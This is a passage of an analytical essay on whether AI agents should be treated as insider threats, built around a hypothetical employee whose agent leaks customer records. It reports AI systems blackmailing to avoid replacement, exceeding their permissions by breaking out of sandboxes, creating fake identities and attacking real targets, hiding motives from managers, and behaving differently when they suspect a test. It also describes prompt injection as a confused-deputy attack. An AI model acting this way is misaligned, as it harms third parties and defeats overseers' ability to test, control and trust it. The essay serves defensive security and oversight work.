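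Account takeover needs no new category either, since the staff still have to lock the account and find out how the password got out.

The existing categories start to become hard to apply when an agent follows planted instructions, as Heilman's own article shows. He applies the three familiar labels to AI. "Malicious" covers an agent that someone has hijacked or deliberately manipulated to act under legitimate credentials, and "compromised" covers prompt-injected agents that attackers exploit as intermediaries. But prompt injection is one of the main ways to hijack an agent, so the case of the email that steered Ruth's agent fits both labels, and his scheme gives an analyst no basis for choosing between them.

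The old label has a better defence than the one Heilman gives. Haber's definition of "compromised" in Alger's article covers devices as well as credentials. A laptop infected with malware may send out files under its owner's login even though nobody has stolen the password and the owner has done nothing wrong. Security teams have long called that laptop compromised. On this reading, a steered agent is another piece of equipment that has come under an outsider's control. A new password won't fix the agent, but it wouldn't clean an infected laptop either.

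This is a good reply, and it shows that planted instructions are closer to the existing scheme than they first appear, though it doesn't settle the matter. The IT staff can find and remove the foreign program on an infected laptop, but Ruth's agent contains nothing foreign. It is the same software her colleagues use, and it read text and acted on it, as it was built to do. The staff can delete the email, but the next one may work just as well. The "compromised" category can cover this case if the programme writes separate instructions for handling it, but that would be very similar to adding a new category.

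### Who answers for an unprompted leak

Overreach is the hardest case for this view. Ruth asked for a one-page note, and the agent attached the customer records. Heilman says that an approved agent can behave like an employee with too many privileges, and may overshare or publish confidential material. But when he matches AI misuse to the three labels, he doesn't include this kind of agent under any of them. His "negligent" examples are employees who paste sensitive content into outside services or trust an AI's output too much, and Ruth did neither.

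Keeping the three labels means treating someone as negligent, and the obvious candidate is whoever deployed the agent. People who hold this view don't see that as a problem. In *Every AI Agent Has a Boss. It's Time We Named Them*, the technology blogger ctsmithiii (2026) argues that agents act for the people and companies that deploy them, and that those people should answer for the results. The blogger interviewed people who build, secure and deploy agents, and who worried about an ordinary failure, in which an agent does what its permissions allow and nobody stops it. A personal blog is weak evidence of what the industry thinks, but the argument doesn't depend on the interviews.

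This argument is strong. A company can't punish an agent by dismissing it, or sue it for the damage. Somebody chose the software, connected it to the customer database and let it send email without a human check. If the incident report blames the agent, the people who made those decisions may not have to explain them, though they should. In many legal systems, employers are already liable for harm their staff cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, so it isn't strange to hold a company responsible for a tool it deployed.

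In practice, companies may struggle to identify the responsible person. Ruth started the task, the IT department connected the database, a manager approved the purchase, and an outside developer trained the model. In *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, Stojan (2026) doubts that companies have assigned responsibility for agents clearly. He cites a February 2026 Arkose Labs survey of 300 business leaders, in which only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose sells protection against bots and fraud, and "very confident" is a high bar. But a company that can't show what the agent did will find it hard to blame the person who deployed it.

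That difficulty is administrative, and a company could fix it by naming an owner for each agent in advance. CISA's scheme also helps somewhat with the outside developer, because its third-party type covers vendors to whom an organisation has granted access for their work. That type may fit if the developer's own staff or servers can reach Ruth's data. If the company only licensed the software and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no access and the type doesn't apply.

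A deeper problem is that who should answer for an incident is a separate question from what went wrong. Suppose two companies' agents leak the same records. One company connected its agent to every database it owned, against the advice of its IT staff. The other limited its agent's access and tested it for weeks, but the agent still attached a file it shouldn't have. Both companies should answer to their customers, but only the first was negligent in the ordinary sense. The remedies also differ, since the first company needs to cut its agent's permissions, while the second needs a different model or a human check before anything goes out. In tests by Guo and colleagues, agents often overshared while completing reasonable requests, which suggests that the second company's experience could be common.

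If a programme files both leaks as "negligence by the deployer", its records will show whom to hold responsible but not whether the company's main problem is its permissions or its agents.

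## The view that an AI agent is itself an insider

Ruth's employer checked her references before giving her a login, and it can still watch for changes in how she works. Some specialists think a company should do something similar for her agent, which also holds access that somebody decided to give it. Paul Martin, a former head of CPNI, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, make the fullest case for this. They made it briefly in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI. That October, they developed it into a journal article, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025).

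### From "person" to "entity"

In this argument, an organisation trusts people by giving them access to things it values, and an insider is a person who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer argue that the same definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Insider risk is then the security risk that comes from trusting anyone or anything with access.

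The part about access applies easily to AI agents. Betrayal is more difficult because it seems to require intent. An employee who betrays a firm knows what the firm expects and acts against it, and Martin and Mercer doubt that language models can do this. They write that a model's misleading answers don't signify deceitful intent, because models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. One of their examples is an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Its instructions indicated that management disapproved of insider trading. Most employees would have understood that they shouldn't make the trade, but the model's stated goal was to make money.

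Martin and Mercer avoid the problem by treating intent as one of several ways insiders differ, along with outside influence, concealment, timing and the extent of their access. For a model, they look for intent in its design, its instructions, or behaviour that emerges without anyone asking for it. This keeps the definition usable, but "betrayal" then means little more than harm from something the company relied on, which would include a lift with a faulty cable. An agent differs from a lift because it chooses its own steps, so the same permission may lead to a harmless note one day and a leak the next. That discretion is probably a better reason than betrayal for treating agents like staff, and an employer can observe it without deciding whether software has intentions.

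Later evidence makes the question of intent harder to dismiss. In June 2026 Anthropic reported indications from the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5 that the model is aware that some actions are transgressive while it takes them. An employee who thinks "I'm not allowed to do this" and does it anyway has done more than make a mistake. Nobody knows whether an internal signal in a model amounts to the same thing, but the signal does distinguish such a case from one where an agent misreads a vague request.

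The other variables are useful for the two cases that the three familiar labels fit worst. One variable is outside influence, which is strong when instructions are planted and absent when an agent overreaches unprompted. Another is when the trouble began. A model may have the flaw before the company buys it or acquire it later, for instance through "prompt-rot", Martin and Mercer's term for what happens when well-meaning developers keep editing an agent's standing instructions. An investigator can record these facts without calling Ruth negligent.

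### Vetting an agent

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into "pre-trust" measures, which an employer applies before giving access; "in-trust" measures, which continue afterwards; and foundations such as governance and culture. They admit that none of the usual checks on a job applicant maps directly onto an AI system and offer analogies instead, some closer than others.

| Check on an employee | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Where the comparison is weak |
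|---|---|---|
| CV | A model card, in which the developer describes a model's purpose and test results | The developer has a product to sell |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could keep | Martin and Mercer describe this only as a possibility |
| Nationality and education | Where the developer built the model, and on what data | Buyers seldom see the training data |
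| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty, moral judgement and "personality" | Personality results are patchy, and a model's behaviour shifts with its instructions |
| Monitoring of computer use | The same monitoring, applied to the agent | An agent with delegated access works under the employee's name |
| Colleagues who report concerns | A second model, from another developer, that checks the agent's output | Both models may miss the same problem |

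The table has no row for debt or grievance because Martin and Mercer find no direct equivalent for debts and remark that AI systems don't take out grievances against their managers. They suggest that the nearest thing to a risky background is a corrupt training dataset or the values a developer has trained into the model. The lack of equivalents for debt and grievance seriously weakens the analogy, because many of CERT's early warning signs point to a motive. The analogy is also weaker for deterrence. A warning that the company monitors downloads may deter a dishonest employee, but Martin and Mercer's version for AI is aimed at outsiders who might manipulate an agent, not at the agent itself.

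Testing makes up for some of this. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, the earlier draft of their article, Martin and Mercer estimate that a team with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, while reliably judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. Ruth's employer can test her agent with a thousand staged temptations, which it couldn't have done with Ruth before her first day at work, and it can repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. In the journal article, Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades need the same scrutiny as the original purchase, because new training data may change what a system does. Human vetting has no close equivalent to an update that may change how the agent behaves while leaving its access the same.

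*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues, however, that no evaluation before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", meaning an agent whose training has left it with subtly wrong goals. The claim is true by definition, since the term covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation and go wrong later, and it doesn't show how common such agents are. It is still a good reason to keep checking an agent after it has passed its tests.

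The survey calls the comparison with human insiders "precise", on the grounds that the most dangerous insiders are apparently loyal staff who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Martin and Mercer think instead that insiders whom a hostile state or crime group recruits and directs could do the most harm. If they are right, the closest machine counterpart to the worst human insider is an agent that follows an outsider's planted instructions, and a company that worried only about its agent's own goals would not be prepared for it.

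### Apollo Research's memorandum

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, brought the argument to the US government in June 2026. The memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) covers "misaligned" models, whose goals and actions depart from what their developers or deployers intended. It reduces the official American definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. Neither element requires malice, so the memorandum avoids the difficulty over betrayal.

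For the first element, Pistillo and colleagues list what AI models can already access. The Pentagon has put models on classified networks, and its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. CISA's definition also covers people with special knowledge of an organisation, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that models are acquiring such knowledge too. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly uses AI models to search for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

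The memorandum matches behaviour that researchers have seen in tests of AI models to offences that insider-risk staff already know. If a model secretly reported its employer's conduct to outsiders, and the report contained classified material, that could be a leak. Tampering with a task could be sabotage, and a model that copied itself to another machine could be stealing government property. Some models have also tried to obtain restricted tools or lied to their overseers, which would make any of these offences harder to catch. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which can release secrets too. The memorandum concedes that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment.

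From these two elements, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. This is fair as a statement about damage, because a leaked file does the same harm whoever sent it, but it is much less convincing about causes and remedies. A human spy may fear prison or confess in an interview, and an employer can't copy a suspect and test each copy under different conditions. In the memorandum's closing section, they also describe the models themselves as functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which nothing in its evidence supports.

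Its recommendations don't depend on that claim. Agencies should test each model adversarially, in conditions that resemble its actual use, for signs that it would misuse its access. After deployment, they should monitor it continuously and promptly report and block misaligned actions. They should also add controls that prevent harm even if both testing and monitoring fail to catch a problem. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model, withdraw its permissions and review the case.

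Ruth's employer could adopt all of this at modest cost. It could give the agent invented customer records, ask for a one-page note, and check what the agent attaches. It could also log what the agent sends, and require a person's approval before the agent emails more than, say, 20 customer records outside the company. The approval requirement would have prevented the leak in all five versions of Ruth's Tuesday evening, as long as the approver wasn't Ruth when she was the thief, or the intruder using her login.

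### The argument from the word "person"

Pistillo and colleagues also point to a gap in the rules. Most American insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person", and the rules for contractors with security clearances define an insider as "personnel". A programme that follows this wording may have no clear duty to look at an AI model. Suppose an analyst at a government agency copies restricted files to an open folder. The insider-risk office opens a case and considers whether the analyst should keep their access. If an agent does the same, the report may go to the IT helpdesk, where somebody moves the files back and closes the ticket.

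The wording of these rules is weak evidence about what an insider is. According to the memorandum, the rules date from a time when insider risk could come only from humans, so the wording does not reflect a decision to exclude software. American statutes also normally count companies as persons, so "person" does not always mean a human being in law. But a court can fine a company, and it has no obvious way to punish an agent.

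Changing "person" to "entity" would make the American and NPSA definitions too broad. The American definitions cover unintentional harm, and NPSA's current definition covers anyone with access, so a program that backs up files every night would also be an insider. Martin and Mercer avoid this because their definition applies only to those who betray trust. A regulator that wanted to cover agents in advance would need to specify which software it meant, perhaps software that chooses its own actions.

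The memorandum suggests that AI models may pose a higher risk than staff, because detection programmes exist only for staff. That conclusion doesn't follow, because agents outside the insider rules are still subject to other security rules. The memorandum itself reports that the Pentagon's agents needed authorisation before they could handle sensitive data. Pistillo and colleagues don't examine how well such controls work, so they have shown only the smaller but useful point that one set of rules omits agents.

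### What models have done in tests

In 2025 Anthropic published the best-known experiments on this subject, under a title that described language models as potential insider threats. According to Fortune, the researchers placed models from several developers in fictional scenarios and gave them goals they could reach only by behaving unethically. In some scenarios the models also faced being shut down. Leading models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Some evaded safeguards, lied or tried to steal company secrets. The researchers thought the consistency across developers suggested a fundamental risk rather than a fault in one company's methods.

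The experiments show that a model can use a company's information against it with no outsider involved. But Anthropic emphasised that it had deliberately limited the models' choices, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen in an office, where an agent that couldn't finish a task could usually report the problem instead.

The tests complicate the objection about motives. Martin and Mercer wrote in their draft that an AI system was unlikely to become hostile merely because its owner was about to decommission it. The published article omits that passage and cites a test in which a model blackmailed its user when the alternative was replacement. Martin and Mercer call the test contrived and its result unsurprising, because the researchers had given the model survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options. Still, a programme could look for conflicts between an agent's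 goal and its employer's plans, which may be the closest equivalent to a grievance in software.

In a July 2026 test that used no fictional threat, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards built into Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

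About one run in five is a high rate, but this was a hacking exercise, so the model already had instructions to break into something. It also harmed third parties while pursuing its assigned task, as did the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month. Martin and Mercer's insider harms the organisation that trusted it, whereas these agents, if anything, went too far in trying to complete their assignments. An employer would still have to answer for the damage, but a programme designed to detect disloyalty would target the wrong behaviour.

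Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million of its own transcripts found these four cases again and no others as severe. That suggests cases this serious are rare, though Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage. The transcripts also came largely from evaluations, training runs and internal logs, so the search provides little evidence about ordinary offices. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its recent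 disclosures.

Newer models are less likely to leave a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November release and describes how Anthropic tested models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. In Ruth's office, the equivalent would be an agent that finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and logs in with it.

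The weakened sandbox makes each of the three figures a poor estimate for real work, so comparing them is more informative than any one figure alone. The twelvefold drop within a few months, which no personnel department could achieve with its staff, suggests that an agent's tendency to overstep depends heavily on how its developer trained it. A company's choice of model and version may therefore matter more than any supervision afterwards.

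### Models that suspect a test

The low figure for Mythos 5.2 may not reflect better conduct, because the model often suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one of AISI's alignment tests. Suspicion needn't affect behaviour, so Anthropic also measured how often it did. The blogger cheema explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

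As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, in which case the sandbox results understate the risk. It may also treat a blackmail story as fiction and play along, which would mean the older results overstate it.

There is some evidence against the second possibility. AISI replayed its July scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although when AISI asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. The model may not have believed AISI, so this isn't conclusive.

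The first possibility is harder to rule out, because good behaviour and suspicion of being tested have risen together in more than one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 and mentioned being tested significantly more often. However, Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox and showed less test awareness in its audits. This is slight evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement, though sandbox behaviour and test awareness were measured in different tests.

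For a company, this strengthens the case for in-trust measures. Employees also behave better when they think someone is watching, and employers don't rely on the job interview alone. If the company keeps records of Ruth's agent working on real invoices and customer emails, those records would be better evidence about the agent than any staged exercise.

### Ruth and her agent in the same report

Calling the agent an insider could help a guilty employee. If the report on Ruth's theft is headed "AI insider", readers may treat her request to the agent as a minor detail, and she has an incentive to encourage that reading. Martin and Mercer's work does little to prevent this, because they regard it as unclear whether an AI system can be accountable in any meaningful sense and find no agreement on who should be accountable in its place.

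Under Martin and Mercer's scheme, Ruth can still be held responsible. Their draft's table of ways people misuse AI systems includes disgruntled employees who generate fake customer complaints and an insider who turns a system's goals against the organisation. In both examples, the human remains an insider. When two employees steal together, a programme opens a file on each, and it could do the same for Ruth and her agent. The risk of shielding her comes mainly from forms with room for only one culprit, or from companies that don't keep the instructions staff give to agents.

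A file on the agent would add little in that case, or when a criminal has taken over Ruth's account, because the agent did what an apparently legitimate user asked. The file would be more useful if the agent had followed planted instructions or overstepped without being prompted. Ruth's employer would then have a reason to suspend the agent's access to the customer database while it found out whether the agent would do it again, as it might suspend an employee's access after a serious leak.

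## The view that agents are a problem of identity and delegated access

Before Ruth's employer can suspend her agent's access, somebody has to know what access it holds and who can withdraw it. Specialists in identity and access management, the branch of security that controls who may log in to what, think this matters much more than whether the agent counts as an insider. They distinguish an agent from an ordinary office tool because it chooses its own steps, and from a colleague to vet because it acts on delegated authority. The company should record who gave the agent which permissions, for what task and for how long, and make sure those permissions end.

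Many people give agents far more access than that. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes users who give agents their own passwords or run them inside their own accounts. The agent can then impersonate the user, and the company can't easily tell which of them did what. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. They regard most of this as old advice, since security staff have always told people not to share passwords.

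### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for this view comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. To let the compiler save statistics on its own use, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in a certain system folder.

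That folder also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The customer had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy says the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and "no way to keep them apart." As a deputy acting for others, it used Tymshare's authority to carry out a customer's request. Nobody had stolen a password or tampered with the compiler. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave it the wider permission.

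Hardy proposed replacing such general permissions with "capabilities". A capability identifies one file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging notes. A customer with no capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, so the trick would fail.

The email that steered Ruth's agent worked much the same way. Its sender could write to Ruth but couldn't open the customer database. The agent could, and it used Ruth's authority on the sender's behalf. "Confused deputy" describes this better than "compromised account" because it doesn't imply that anyone broke in.

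Language models are harder to fix than compilers. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He traces the weakness behind prompt injection to the fact that models only predict the next piece of text from the text so far, and he doubts that developers can ever remove that weakness completely.

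This also limits Hardy's remedy. Tymshare's programmers could specify in the compiler's code which capability to use for each file. A language model chooses by reading text, so if it holds capabilities for both the mailbox and the customer database, a planted instruction may lead it to use both. Capabilities would still protect Ruth's company if something outside the model withheld the ones the task didn't need.

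David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't query Ruth's customer database, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. This would have prevented the leak, but it would also stop the agent from looking up an order when a real customer emailed to ask about it, which is the sort of work Ruth wants to hand over. Her employer would have to decide how much of that convenience to give up.

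### The April 2026 guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, warns about the confused deputy by name. The US National Security Agency, one of the co-authors, announced it on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). The agencies divide the risks into five classes:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs.
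- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure. For example, a system may check an agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. One that has to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structure:** agents and tools depend on one another, so one agent's invented answer can become another agent's fact.
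- **Accountability:** several agents contribute to a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can establish which of them caused a mistake.

These classes describe weaknesses in a system, whereas the insider categories mostly describe a person. The classes aren't always easier to apply. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider gets an update agent to delete security logs. The agencies list this under behaviour, but they explain that the agent's permissions allowed the deletion whoever asked for it, so an analyst could just as well call it a privilege problem.

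Their main example of a privilege risk is an agent that handles purchasing. The organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because they show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

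To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, which other systems can check, and to be listed in a register. Systems should refuse any unlisted agent. An agent should have only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done, and should need a new credential for each high-impact action. It shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. Any permissions it passes to another agent should carry an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

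The agencies say that the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They suggest requiring approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the malicious insider in the agencies' example.

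The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. For Ruth's employer, that would probably mean keeping the agent away from customer prices. Few companies that have bought agents for office work are likely to follow this advice, and the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, has not followed it either.

In August 2026 the Australian agency applied the guidance to a real case. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The agency treated the case as a problem of behaviour, but it looks at least as much like a problem of permissions. The booking system apparently let one gym member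 remove another from a waiting list, which it shouldn't allow with or without an agent.

### One task with two kinds of permission

Suppose Ruth again asks her agent for the one-page note to the partner company about contract renewals. At one company, the agent inherits all her access, while at another it gets a permission made for this task.

| | All of Ruth's access | A permission for this task |
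|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Her mailbox, the shared files and 4,000 customer records | 4,000 renewal dates, without names or prices |
| What it can send | Any email, to anyone | One email, to the partner company |
| How long the access lasts | Until somebody cancels it | 30 minutes |
| What the company has on record | Ruth's login was in use | Ruth lent her agent the renewal dates on Tuesday at 18:00, for the renewal note |

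With the narrow permission, the agent can't read the customer records, so it can't attach them even if the model makes a mistake. The company therefore doesn't have to rely on the developer's training to prevent this. A planted email can't steer the agent during this task, because the agent has no access to the mailbox. An intruder who copies the agent's credential at 18:10 can use it to read only a list of dates, and by 19:00 the credential gives no access to anything.

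The narrow permission is much less useful if the intruder has Ruth's password, because anyone logged in as Ruth can ask for another permission. In the mailing firm case, a permission limited to names and addresses would have protected the prices despite Ruth's vague instruction, but only if the person who set the limit had thought about the task more carefully than she did.

Much of the technology already exists. The permission would typically be a token, a digital pass that the agent holds. An ordinary token often grants something as broad as "read the customer database", and anyone who obtains a copy can use it. NIST points to newer standards that allow far more detailed requests, and to one that ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. Developers are also working on tokens whose authority shrinks each time one agent passes work to another.

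Deciding what the permission should cover is harder. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper released for public comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The renewal note is an easy case because anyone can see which data it requires. But if Ruth asks her agent to find out why sales fell in the north, nobody knows which files matter until the agent has looked at them.

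The company could then give the agent broad access after all, or have it request permission as it goes. Frequent requests bring back the problem of people approving them without much attention, which Fisher and Galluzzo call consent fatigue. One alternative they mention is a "flight plan", in which the user approves the agent's planned actions in advance. This seems promising for routine work, but the investigation into northern sales would soon depart from any plan.

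Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources, and whether its user is authorised to see the result. Ruth may be allowed to see each customer's price and each supplier's contract. An agent that combines them can work out the company's profit on every sale, which her employer may never have meant to show her.

NIST has no finished answer yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. A blog post of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still collecting comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

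### An owner for each agent

Ruth gives her agent access to the renewal dates for half an hour, but the agent may stay in use for years and be given temporary access many times. Advocates of identity controls therefore want a named person to be responsible for each agent for as long as it is in use.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, calls this person the "named sponsor" and imagines what could happen without one. A team in a hurry runs a new purchasing agent on an existing software account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Nobody had decided what the agent was allowed to do or been assigned to monitor it. Bradshaw invented the incident, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the shortcut is plausible.

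At Ruth's company, the owner might be the sales director. The director would decide what access the agent may ever borrow, check from time to time that the agent still needs it, and shut the agent down when the company stops using it. If Ruth leaves for a competitor, the director would also make sure that any access she lent the agent is no longer valid.

An owner would help most with the unprompted leak, for which Ruth wasn't to blame. The director accepted the risk that the agent would overshare, and now has to get the agent fixed or withdraw it. That doesn't make the director negligent. The incident report can name the owner in one field and the cause in another, so the company knows who must act without accusing anybody.

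The agencies' guidance likewise asks organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" for agents in their policies. Such a policy does little unless the owner has the time and authority to act on it. A manager listed as the owner of 200 agents isn't really supervising any of them, and one who has to ask another department to cut off an agent's access may be too late.

### "The hard parts of both"

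*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader agenda for the field, led by researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, and the AI-security company Irregular. It argues that agents combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. Agents need access to many internal systems, as employees do, and like outside attackers they can act in such numbers and so quickly that methods that depend on human attention can't keep up.

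If 300 employees at a company each run three agents, the company has 900 more holders of inside access to watch. Its investigators can interview an employee or talk to a manager, but they can't do anything similar for 900 agents working through the night. The usual defences against outsiders don't help either, because they are designed to keep people out, and the company has deliberately given the agents access.

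The phrase comes from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who also co-wrote the agenda. In *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*, Shlegeris (2025) wrote about AI systems that might turn against the company using them, and expected such systems to need "extremely broad, fine-grained access". Gekker and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with short-lived identities and permissions for a specific task instead of access to everything the user can reach.

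The two positions are compatible for an agent like Ruth's, which may need hundreds of files over a year but only a few in any hour. They are harder to reconcile for an agent that does an engineer's whole job. If each new file requires permission, somebody has to grant it, and the company loses much of the time it hoped to save.

The "hard parts" claim is an argument from analogy, and the agenda doesn't support it with measurements. The agenda does report a workshop of 14 experts, where permission frameworks for agents, the proposed remedy, came third in importance among 68 possible projects. The frameworks scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for the best project. That score falls when a project takes a lot of effort or when many others are already working on it, so the high importance ranking doesn't imply that good permission systems will take little effort to build.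 Some of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI-security services or agent oversight.

### Identity specialists who call agents insiders

Some people who favour identity controls also call agents insiders. Rex Booth of SailPoint told SecureWorld that the category now includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". He wants companies to monitor all their identities continuously, rather than relying on vetting or periodic access reviews. SailPoint sells products for this. In *Executive Q&A*, Lasky (2026) interviews John Sahlin of the technology contractor GDIT about managing agents' privileges, under a headline that calls agents "digital insiders". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat".

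Calling an agent an "insider" seems to make little difference to what these specialists recommend. Ruth's security manager and her IT director could disagree about whether her agent is an insider and still give it the same 30-minute permission.

### Access that the job requires

Narrow permissions do the least to stop Ruth the thief. Her job requires her region's customer list, with prices and renewal dates. She can request it for a quarterly review, as she does every quarter, and the system will grant it. Even if the permission is narrow and expires within half an hour, she keeps the copy she sent to her private mailbox.

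*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares 21 systems in which users control what their agents may do. Six have no stated threat model. The threat models of the other 15 cover outside data, third-party tools, the agent's provider or an agent that makes honest mistakes, but none includes a dishonest user. This is reasonable for systems meant to protect the user, but an employer who buys one shouldn't expect it to catch an employee who steals.

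Blocking files sent to private addresses, or requiring someone else to approve large exports, would still make Ruth's theft harder. But those are ordinary controls on employees, and she could get around them by photographing the screen.

Permissions can also fail because an agent gets round them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting software flaws or finding forgotten credentials. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, contrasts two recent cases. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, the agents that acted on the live internet didn't have to escape from the test environment, because it let them do more than they were authorised to do. Tighter limits on their internet access would have been the obvious remedy. OpenAI's models, however, circumvented the controls meant to isolate them. A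 company facing that behaviour needs stronger barriers or a better-behaved model, because reducing an agent's permissions won't restrain it if it can break the system that enforces them.

The last objection is that identity teams, who would run such a programme, manage accounts and permissions and seldom deal with motive, discipline or an employee's welfare. They might notice that Ruth has started requesting more data than usual, but they probably wouldn't know that she had lost a promotion, and they couldn't discipline her or offer her help.

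SecureWorld describes two partly overlapping problems, one with the workforce and one with autonomous systems that have delegated privileges. Dividing the work this way is sensible, provided the two teams talk to each other. If Ruth is exhausted and approves everything her agent requests, the identity team can limit the damage by narrowing the agent's permissions, but a manager has to reduce her workload.

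## Does working through an AI agent make misuse more likely?

Narrow permissions limit what Ruth's agent can take if she tells it to steal, but they don't affect whether she tells it to. If working through an agent also made employees more willing to steal, her employer would face more thieves, and their agents would make them more capable.

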